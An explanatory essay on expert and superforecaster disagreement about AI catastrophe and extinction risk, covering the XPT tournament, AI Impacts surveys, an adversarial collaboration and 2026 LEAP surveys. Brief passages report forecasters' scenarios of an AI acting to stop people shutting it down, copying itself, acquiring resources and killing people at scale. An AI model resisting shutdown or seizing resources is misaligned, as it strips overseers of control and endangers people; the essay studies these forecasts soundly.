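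Participants with higher forecasts listed ways an AI could kill on that scale, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, tiny self-replicating machines and attacks on supply chains. They added that an AI might need to succeed only once, and that it could kill people without hating them. It might act first to stop people from shutting it down, use up resources people need to survive, or cool the planet to suit its hardware. Several AI systems might also fight each other over resources and kill people in the process.

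The teams also disagreed about how people would respond to AI. Optimists expected governments to regulate it successfully and companies to keep it away from critical systems, because the danger would be obvious. Pessimists thought people would hand control to AI because it would be so much more efficient. They also thought AI safety research was falling behind, partly because no company or country wanted to bear the cost alone and partly because the danger sounded strange.

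The argument about remote populations applies to extinction but not to a catastrophe that kills one person in ten. Most of the groups' disagreement about 2100 was over whether a catastrophe would happen at all, so the arguments about regulation and control, which benchmark results could not settle, probably mattered more.

### Four months of argument

Teammates voted on who won the XPT's cash prizes for good arguments. In some exchanges, one person pointed out a fact that another had overlooked, and the other revised a forecast. Other exchanges were unproductive. Karger recalls experts citing the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at 10%, and superforecasters replying that this was just one philosopher's opinion.

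In the first private forecasts, the median superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 6%. The final medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. The narrowing came entirely from the experts lowering their forecasts, because the superforecasters started lower and also moved down.

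Karger and colleagues don't put much weight on the change. It is statistically significant only if each forecast is independent, and these forecasters had spent months talking to each other. News about AI safety may have reassured the experts while the tournament was running. Some experts also dropped out, and a median can fall because worried people leave, even if nobody changes their mind. Karger and colleagues conclude that neither side changed the other's views much.

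The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked participants to work on at least 15 questions each and encouraged them to look at more, so they had limited time for the few disagreements that mattered most. This may partly explain why their disagreement persisted. But more time and structure may not have helped much, because neither side substantially changed its views in a later, more focused study that FRI describes in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

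The participants agreed more about where extra resources should go. In surveys before and after the tournament, FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time. But when FRI asked how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these dangers, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear weapons first and AI second. They may have thought nuclear weapons were the bigger problem overall but AI was more neglected.

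Other decisions depend on which group's forecast is right. Rodriguez mentions the economist Matt Clancy's analysis of whether faster scientific progress is worth its dangers. Using the superforecasters' forecasts instead of the experts' made a large difference to that analysis. Karger advises trying both numbers and being less confident in the conclusion if it changes. He warns against taking the midpoint, because both forecasts could be too high or both too low.

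### What surveys of AI researchers find

In the AI Impacts surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, Grace and her colleagues asked researchers, most of whom had no special interest in extinction, to suppose that machines could outperform humans at every task. The researchers then divided 100% probability among possible long-run effects, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median researcher gave 5% to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" in all three surveys.

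In 2022 and 2023 they also asked some respondents for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was again 5%. They asked others for the chance that people's *inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second answer should have been lower. The most likely explanation is that describing a specific way for things to go wrong made the outcome easier to imagine, though the gap could also have arisen because different people answered the two questions and medians tend to land on round numbers.

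In 2023 another group answered a version of the question limited to the next 100 years, and the median was again 5%. The median was the same for a century as for all of time, which suggests that many respondents use "5%" to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about".

These answers aren't directly comparable to the XPT experts' 3%, because they include outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered, and most have no deadline. They are similar in size, though, as were some other forecasts from the time. Hadshar lists Metaculus predictions of 1.9% for extinction from AI by 2100 and about 4% for a catastrophe, both between the forecasts of the two XPT groups.

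### Percentages, odds and reference points

Changing how people enter a small probability can affect their answers far more than changing the wording. In FRI's survey of the public, the median chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 2% at first, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. When the same people answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the known probabilities of eight to ten rare events, the median was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

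FRI changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples, so this is not purely a comparison of odds with percentages, though readers have often taken it as one. The examples seem to account for much of the difference. When the researchers removed the least likely examples, several people picked the lowest number that remained. They may have had no number in mind and just wanted to say "very unlikely". In that case, 1 in 30 million is no better a measure of their beliefs than 2%.

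Karger thinks reference points may still help, and tried one on Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that the chance of an American dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, which was closer to the right answer of about one in 50,000. A single example can't show that reference points help on average. And no one knows the true chance of extinction from AI, so no one can say which of the public's two answers was closer.

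When Karger spoke in 2024, FRI had not tried the test on experts or superforecasters. One of its employees expected a smaller effect on them, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that an effect hundreds of times smaller would still matter. The reader was right, because even a thousandfold drop would reduce the experts' 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

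The XPT superforecasters were willing to give very small numbers, such as one in a million for extinction by 2030. This makes it less likely that their 0.38% for 2100 was just a vague "very unlikely" that they had to express as a percentage. But if the percentage format inflated the experts' answers more than the superforecasters', it could explain some of the gap between the two groups.

The background material could have influenced the answers too. Another reader noticed that FRI showed participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The experts' median started at 6%, close to those four. But the superforecasters read the same list and started at 0.5%, so the list can't explain the gap unless the superforecasters paid less attention to it.

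### Recruitment and dropout

Perhaps the experts were more worried than the superforecasters because FRI had recruited experts who were already worried. Among the experts, 44% reported spending more than 200 hours in the previous year working on threats to humanity's survival, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. People rarely choose such work if they think the threats are negligible. The experts' much stronger links to effective altruism also suggest that they were already worried.

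Who chose to take part could also have reduced the gap. Karger suggests that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend four months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. If others declined for the same reason, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general.

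The AI Impacts surveys are a partial check, because Grace and her colleagues chose whom to contact by publication record. The researchers' answers were about as high as the XPT experts', but most of those contacted never replied, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject. The nuclear experts' forecasts are another check. In *The Precipice*, which many effective altruists have read, Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%. One reader pointed out that a group who had absorbed effective altruist views should therefore have given a low figure for nuclear extinction, but the nuclear experts gave 0.5%.

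Karger considers the experts' much higher dropout rate a serious problem for measuring changes of mind. Dropout is a less plausible cause of the gap itself, because the gap was wider in the first private round than at the end. Recruitment probably explains some of the gap, but no one has measured how much.

### Reasoning without feedback

Karger and colleagues favour a psychological explanation for the persistent disagreement. Four months of arguments should have brought ideal reasoners closer together, because they would have updated their probabilities with each good argument. But people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Karger and colleagues suggest that people do this more when the outcome is so far off that they will never be embarrassed by being wrong.

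Researchers found that people who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future. Their forecasts on near-term questions, whose answers could soon be checked, were much like everyone else's. These people also overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

This is consistent with wishful or fearful thinking, but also with an ordinary belief about AI. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it far surpasses human abilities should expect a fairly normal 2024 and a very risky 2070. People also commonly assume that others share their opinions, which could explain the overestimates. Misjudging a colleague's opinion doesn't make one's own opinion about AI wrong.

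The explanation should apply to both sides. A superforecaster who expects nothing extraordinary before 2100 is as safe from embarrassment as an expert who expects disaster, and can dismiss unwelcome arguments just as easily. So even if the explanation is right about why neither side moved, we can't use it to judge which side should have.

A better test would compare the same people's accuracy as the dates approach. FRI hopes to do this with outcomes in 2024, 2030 and 2050.

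### Base rates and a fragile world

Superforecasters usually start with how often similar things have happened and then adjust for the details of the case, while experts are more likely to start with the details. This would explain why the groups agreed about asteroids, where the history is informative, but disagreed about AI. One participating superforecaster thought many of the others saw recent progress in AI as the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before.

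But the answer depends on which history one uses. Our species has survived for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries. If the average risk of extinction were one in 3,000 per century, the chance between 2022 and 2100 would be about 0.03%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI alone is more than ten times that. They had made a large adjustment for AI being new, but disagreed with the experts about how large it should be.

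Karger gives a reason to trust each group. Superforecasters have shown that they can forecast accurately in ordinary times, but if AI is changing the world quickly, only people who follow it closely may understand what is coming. The results so far don't show which group is more reliable. The superforecasters' caution made their forecasts less accurate on AI benchmarks but more accurate on carbon capture, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

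Some of the disagreement may be about the world in general rather than AI. Participants who gave higher forecasts for the risk of catastrophe from AI also tended to give higher ones for nuclear weapons and disease. They may see civilisation as fragile, while others expect people to notice dangers and deal with them in time. Or they may expect AI to make the other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a disease. Karger says the data can't distinguish general pessimism from a reasoned belief that the risks are connected.

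### Lower forecasts from the best predictors of opinion

Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts, and so had the highest reciprocal scores, were less worried about AI. Hadshar compares the top fifth of each group with the whole group.

| Chance by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top fifth of superforecasters | All AI experts | Top fifth of AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
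| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

The gap between experts and superforecasters is much smaller among the top scorers. Their experts' forecast for catastrophe is 1.6 times their superforecasters', compared with 5.6 times in the full groups. The top experts' forecast for extinction is lower than the median for all superforecasters. If people who understand others' views also forecast distant events better, this would be a good reason to favour the lower forecasts.

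That argument has two problems. The top fifth of the AI experts was only five people, so each of their medians is one person's answer. The scoring may also have favoured people with low forecasts. Participants earned part of their score by predicting the superforecasters' median, which was low, so a worried expert who assumed the superforecasters shared their views would have scored badly on that part even if they were right about AI. Familiarity with one another's views may also have helped the superforecasters.

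### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked LEAP's panel about catastrophe, using the same threshold of 10% of people dying within five years. The panel gave separate forecasts for different scenarios of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for a catastrophe caused by AI come from FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

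| Catastrophe caused by AI | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even under rapid progress, LEAP's median for 2100 is lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without assuming any scenario. A panelist who gave the median answer for each scenario, and thought the slow and rapid scenarios equally likely, would put the overall chance at 6%, half the XPT figure. The gap could arise because the XPT recruited unusually worried experts, but also because LEAP's panel includes economists and policy specialists and answered almost four years later.

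It is unclear whether the gap between experts and superforecasters has narrowed, because FRI's summary of the survey gives only the experts' medians for catastrophe. The experts' 2% in the slow scenario is almost the same as the superforecasters' 2.13% in the XPT, but it assumes slow progress. Superforecasters have moved closer to experts on when AGI will arrive and how large AI's impact will be, but they could have done so without becoming more worried that AI will kill people.

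FRI also asked about the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which the median expert put at 15% under rapid progress. FRI calculated the share of the total risk that each expert attributed to AI, and the median share was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. If the 2% risk from AI under slow progress is 30% of the total, other causes account for roughly 5 percentage points in both scenarios, so nearly all of the added risk under rapid progress comes from AI.

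Experts who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming involved in every route to disaster, so a catastrophe without AI was hard to imagine. Others saw nuclear war and pandemics as substantial dangers even without AI. Part of this disagreement is over what counts as an AI catastrophe. If a terrorist uses AI to design a disease, one forecaster may call the result an AI catastrophe and another a biological one.

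### A smaller disaster

In the same survey, FRI asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert said 62%, and the public said 35%. Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed, though superforecasters were slightly more worried.

Superforecasters and experts also agreed about the timing. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would happen by 2031, and a 50% chance by 2035. Combined with their forecasts for 2050, these figures imply about a 35% chance of a major AI disaster by 2035 for the median superforecaster and about 31% for the median expert. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. They less often expected transport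 accidents or people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

This question is event-like and has a target date 24 years away, so those two features aren't enough to make experts and superforecasters disagree. They may have agreed partly because fatal accidents and expensive cyberattacks are common enough to estimate their frequency, even if AI has rarely caused them. The threshold for a catastrophe is about 16 million times as many deaths, and nothing like that has happened in modern times.

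A forecaster can expect the smaller disaster and doubt the larger one without contradiction. Some LEAP forecasters thought early disasters would lead governments to require protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. On that view, an accident that kills 50 people in 2035 might make a catastrophe in 2050 less likely.

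## Whether views on AI progress explain views on catastrophe

People may disagree about catastrophe only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. If everyone thought very advanced AI equally dangerous, those who expected it sooner would give a higher chance of catastrophe this century. They should then give similar chances if they all assume the same speed of progress.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe two imaginary forecasters, Alice and Bob. Alice sees a 1% chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, and Bob sees a 40% chance. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI transforms economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely if it doesn't. They differ because Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so they will almost agree once they know whether it happened by 2030.

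In general, a forecast of catastrophe has three parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe given advanced AI) + remainder

The remainder is the chance of a catastrophe without advanced AI. For Bob, the first two parts multiply to 44% × 90%, or 39.6%, and the remainder is about 0.4%. If different views on the speed of AI progress explain the disagreement about catastrophe, real forecasters should resemble Alice and Bob, who differ widely on P(advanced AI) but agree on P(catastrophe given advanced AI).

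### Extinction forecasts that assume AGI

Forecasts of this kind were collected in a survey after the XPT, not in the tournament itself. Respondents gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200, once assuming that AGI had arisen by 2070 and once assuming a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy by 2070. Hadshar gives the medians for 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts. The first row shows the same people's forecasts from the tournament (only 21 of the experts had answered there), so its figures are lower than the medians for all tournament participants.

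| Chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, caused by AI, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2100, assuming 15% growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, assuming 15% growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

When both groups assumed AGI, the superforecasters' forecast for 2100 rose more than fourfold and the experts' rose threefold. The ratio of the experts' forecast to the superforecasters' fell only from about 9 to 6, and the gap grew from 1.8 to 5 percentage points. If different views on the speed of progress fully explained the disagreement, the two groups would have given the same forecast under this assumption.

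The survey also asked how likely AGI was by 2070, and the medians were 13% for superforecasters and 20% for AI experts. Putting these into the formula gives a rough idea of how much each part matters, though medians from different questions may not be consistent with each other. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' 20% but kept their own views of the danger, their forecast for extinction by 2100 would have risen from 0.225% to only about 0.29%. If they had kept their 13% but adopted the experts' views of the danger, both with and without AGI, it would have risen to about 1.65%, most of the way to the experts' 2%.

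The survey is a weak test, however. With 23 experts, a few people can move the median a long way. The tournament question was also about extinction caused by AI, while the survey question didn't name a cause. In the tournament, the superforecasters as a whole put extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, the same figure they gave in the survey on the assumption of AGI. Some of the apparent fourfold rise may therefore come from counting nuclear war and disease. If other causes made up half a percentage point of each group's answer, AI would account for 0.5% among superforecasters and 5.5% among experts. The ratio would then be 11, higher than it was without assuming AGI.

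Forecasters who assume AGI by 2070 can still disagree about how soon it will arrive. An expert may picture AGI in 2045, with 55 years left for something to go wrong before 2100, while a superforecaster pictures it in 2068. Different expected dates could therefore explain some of the remaining gap. The forecasts for 2200 are consistent with this, because the extra century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but barely changed the experts'.

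### Sceptics and concerned participants

Rosenberg and colleagues studied the disagreement more closely in April and May 2023 through an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they differ. They recruited 11 sceptics from the XPT who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% and written good rationales. Nine of these sceptics were superforecasters. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. Rosenberg and colleagues chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them doesn't show how much experts in general disagree.

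Participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, summarising each other's views. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to governments and the public taking AI more seriously after GPT-4's release, rather than to anything a sceptic had said.

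Sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with medians of 90% and 88%. If all the risk comes from futures with such AI, dividing each group's forecast of catastrophe by its median gives the chance of catastrophe once such AI exists, about 0.13% for sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. By this measure, almost none of the disagreement about catastrophe is about whether powerful AI will arrive this century.

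The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about faster progress. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance of a year with more than 15% economic growth by 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. But this difference hardly affects their forecasts of catastrophe. The concerned group's median forecast was 26% with such growth and about 20% without it, while the sceptics' was 0.5% with it and about 0.1% without it. A sceptic who adopted the concerned group's 43% but kept the sceptics' forecasts for each case would end up at about 0.27%. A concerned participant who adopted the sceptics' 2% in the same way would end up at about 20%.

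One concerned participant thought growth on this scale would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean humanity had survived at least a year with AI powerful enough to produce it. Similar reasoning might explain why the XPT's experts gave a lower chance of extinction after explosive growth than after AGI.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the gap was not mainly about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

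Misunderstanding also seems an unlikely cause, because each side could summarise most of the other's main arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study noticed that the sceptics left one argument out when they listed the concerned side's best ones. The missing argument was that *avoiding* extinction would require many things to go right. The sceptics often made the reverse argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

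The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, when humans arrived. Someone who starts from that history will see great danger in any AI much more capable than people, whether it arrives in 2040 or 2090.

### Questions that would change people's minds

Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts of catastrophe. They and the researchers proposed about 250 and tested 33 as quick forecasts. For each, participants estimated the chance of the event and the chance of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if it didn't.

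The crux expected to bring the groups closest together was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the wild. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities by the end of 2030, the two would move further apart, to 0.22% and 30.5%. If evaluators didn't, the forecasts would be about 0.2% and 19.4%. Averaged over both outcomes, the gap shrinks by a little over one percentage point, or about 5%, mostly because the concerned participant's forecast would fall if evaluators didn't find the abilities.

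A figure of 5% is less disappointing than it sounds, because no single question could have closed much of the gap on average. Each person's current forecast already averages the forecasts they would make after each possible answer, weighted by how likely they think that answer is. If two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect learning whether it happens to change the gap between them in percentage points, unless one would overtake the other. A good crux therefore has to be something whose probability they disagree about, like the growth that divides Alice and Bob. Very low forecasts also limit how much change a person can expect. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their forecast will ever rise to 1%.

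Several surprises together might have a larger effect, but the study didn't collect forecasts that assumed more than one event. The essay *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* argues that asking everyone the same conditional questions can also miss the source of a disagreement if people divide up the world differently. It suggests taking another person's model and filling in one's own probabilities.

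Even so, it is informative that many questions about AI progress explained little of the disagreement. In both groups, the median forecaster expected that learning whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 would not change their forecast of catastrophe. If AI solved novel mathematics problems by 2030, the sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's would fall from about 24% to 20%. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If the participants predicted their own reactions correctly, these results should have done little to bring the two groups' forecasts closer.

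Both groups would learn more from seeing people like themselves change their minds. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether the XPT's median superforecaster would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI to at least 5%. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named researchers in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates of the risk. The sceptics' median wouldn't move at all if those researchers halved their estimates. Rosenberg and colleagues think people would mostly treat a change of mind among their peers as a sign of important new evidence, though some may simply defer to them.

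In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person which events would most change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, then what would matter next if those events happened. The researchers turned the resulting tree of indicators into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated questions by how much they expected the answers to change their minds.

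The researchers compared 13 of the new questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. For questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative. The table shows how informative some of the questions were, as a percentage of what a forecaster would learn from being told for certain whether AI causes extinction.

| Question | Average score |
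|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems deprive many people of assets, votes, movement or other basic freedoms (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power (by 2050) | 1.59% |
| A well-known bet on the Turing test (platform question) | 0.27% |
| AI matches human intelligence (platform question) | 0.14% |

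Superforecasters expected to learn much more from AI doing serious harm than from AI matching human intelligence. The trend-like question about revenue came third, so they did find some measures of progress useful. Experts put more weight on advanced capabilities and on whether developers had aligned AI.

With only eight raters, the ranking of individual questions could easily change. The experts were also all highly concerned about AI risk and the superforecasters were all relatively sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues can't tell whether the two groups' preferences differ because of their professions or their existing views.

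### Harm over a thousand years

Rosenberg and colleagues found much more agreement when they asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. They asked for the chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people's lives very bad (below 4 on a ten-point scale of well-being). The median sceptic said 30% and the median concerned participant 40%.

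The concerned group placed most of this risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. One sceptic said his view of the risk would differ substantially if the question were about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century.

The groups agree that AI will probably surpass people at most cognitive work by 2100, but they disagree about how long AI will then take to become dominant. This partly supports the idea that the disagreement is about speed. Some sceptics argued that an AI would also need strong physical abilities, or that a "long tail" of tasks would still need humans. Benchmarks and forecasts of AGI wouldn't measure that delay. The Forecasting Research Institute says it still needs to explain why sceptics expect a long gap between powerful AI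 and AI dominance.

Timing can't account for everything, though. A constant yearly risk that adds up to 30% over a thousand years would come to about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the sceptics' forecast of existential catastrophe. The sceptics could consistently hold both views if they thought most of the harm would fall short of extinction, or that the yearly risk would rise over time. It is also unclear how much weight the thousand-year answers deserve, because the question covered different kinds of harm as well as a later deadline, and nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years.

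### From forecasts of computing power to transformative AI

Hadshar used the XPT superforecasters' median forecasts of measured trends as inputs to Cotra's model, which gave about a 35% chance that developers could afford to train transformative AI by 2070. When the survey asked superforecasters directly for the chance of transformative AI by 2070, their median answer was 3.75%.

The superforecasters' views may be consistent despite the difference between these two numbers, because the 35% still relies on Cotra's estimate of the computation required. Hadshar thinks the participants would probably have rejected that estimate and other assumptions in the model. A superforecaster who gave the model a 10% chance of being right, and saw no other route to transformative AI, would arrive at 3.5% without contradiction.

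Developers who can afford the computation might also lack the right methods or data to build the AI, and companies might be slow to use it. The survey defined transformative AI as a year of more than 15% world economic growth, which might not happen even if AI could do most jobs. The superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI, whose definition didn't require such growth. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered the questions that supplied the model's inputs, while 78 answered the survey.

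The exercise shows that the superforecasters' low expectations for computing power explain only a small part of their doubts about transformative AI. With Cotra's own inputs, the model gives about a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The superforecasters' median inputs lower this to about 60%, and even their most conservative inputs give 31%. Yet when asked directly about 15% growth by 2100, they gave it a 3% chance. Their forecasts for chips and spending turned out to be too low, but correcting them would have left most of the gap between 3% and Cotra's 78%. That gap came from beliefs that forecasts of computing power can't resolve, such as how much computation is enough and how quickly AI can change an economy.

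### Economists' forecasts

Economists have a similar dispute about growth. In 2025 Cunningham argued that people who disagree about AI's effect on the economy mainly disagree about how capable AI will become. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Sixty-nine economists gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario.

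The median economist expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year over the five years to 2030, or 3.3% if AI progress was rapid. The researchers extended the variance calculation they had used for LEAP, separating the rapid scenario from the other two combined. About 84% of the variation in the growth forecasts came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about how likely the scenarios were. For the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement within a given scenario accounted for 39.7% of the variation, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios were accounted for 0.2%.

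The economists' answers show why the difference is so large. The middle half of them gave rapid progress a 6.7% to 20% chance, a range of about 13 percentage points. If growth is about one point higher under rapid progress, going from the bottom of that range to the top raises an overall growth forecast by only 0.13 points. But the middle half of their forecasts for growth *under* rapid progress ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points. Disagreement about capabilities would matter far more if economists expected capable AI to transform growth.

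Economists may also have interpreted "rapid progress" differently, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues think this happened only to a limited extent, because the economists who departed from the description mostly made the same changes, assuming faster progress on cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics. The researchers also acknowledge that even the rapid scenario may fall short of what some people in the AI industry expect.

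The pace of AI progress probably matters more for catastrophe than for growth. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress, a fivefold difference. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one would raise an overall forecast by about one point. That is large for a forecast of a few per cent, but only a twentieth of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group in 2023.

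## Policy decisions, other single events and the Metaculus record

In 2026, LEAP participants forecast one particular government decision, and the median answers of experts and superforecasters were the same. The common summary is that the two groups also disagree about policy. That idea goes back to the XPT, where people who disagreed about catastrophe also disagreed about whether regulators would step in. Forecasting a single decision is a narrower task than estimating the risk of catastrophe, which requires judging both whether regulation will come and whether it will work.

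### When a government will restrict an AI release

In the same 2026 survey as the catastrophe question, LEAP participants forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The median expert also gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

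If each date means the end of that year, these figures imply roughly an 11% chance of a restriction in each year up to 2028, and 16–18% in each later year until one happens. The experts had no record of blocked releases to extrapolate from, so they had to guess how often governments would both want to block a release and be able to do so.

Some participants expected an early restriction because Anthropic had voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that AI had become dangerous enough for governments to act. They also thought the EU might use its powers under Article 93 of its AI Act, which took effect in August 2026. Participants who gave later dates argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold back dangerous models themselves, and that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than whether a company may release it.

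On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended any foreign national's access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive didn't count, though most people would probably call it a government restricting AI models, because the question was about restrictions on release and Anthropic had already released both models. It might well have counted if the government had issued it before the release.

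Someone who expected the US government to intervene in 2026 was therefore right about its willingness to act, but gets no credit on this question. The answer could also stay "no" for years, however worried governments are, if companies keep withholding their most dangerous models. As with the Millennium Prize question, participants had to predict a procedure as well as what would happen in the world.

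The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) said it would watch whether government action on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and related models met the criteria. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, which covers the next LEAP survey (closed July 7), gives no update on the question.

### How equal medians can hide disagreement

Forecasters could still disagree widely on the release question despite the equal medians. Suppose five experts think a restriction will become more likely than not by 2027, 2028, 2030, 2036 and 2050, while five superforecasters say 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031 and 2032. Both medians are 2030, but the experts' dates span 23 years and the superforecasters' span three. A randomly chosen expert and superforecaster would differ by more than six years on average.

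FRI's summary gives only medians for the release question, so it doesn't show whether the real answers look like this. The range from 2028 to 2034 is the typical expert's own uncertainty, not the range of opinion among experts. Some of the agreement may also come from people without a firm view settling on 2030 because it is a round number and the target date of many other LEAP questions.

Policy forecasts can be very uncertain. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a smaller exercise, a three-hour workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts estimated the chance that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The central forecast was 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The odds at the top of that interval are about 13 times the odds at the bottom. Eleven participants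 are too few to establish what forecasters or experts in general think.

Much of the disagreement about policy may be among experts. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (July 2026), foreign-policy experts disagreed on almost everything about who, by 2035, would have the most advanced AI and how the world would govern it. Almost all of them thought governments were failing to keep pace.

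A gap between medians can also mislead, because the group that expects a milestone sooner is not necessarily more impressed by AI. In a LEAP survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' accuracy by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that many people who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little, partly because so many AI systems attempt the benchmark that one could eventually pass by luck.

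### Authoritarian governments and cybercrime

Experts and superforecasters in the 2026 survey also agreed on how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index, and the median forecaster in both groups expected the number to stay about the same. This kind of agreement is easy to reach because both groups could see the present count and expected little change.

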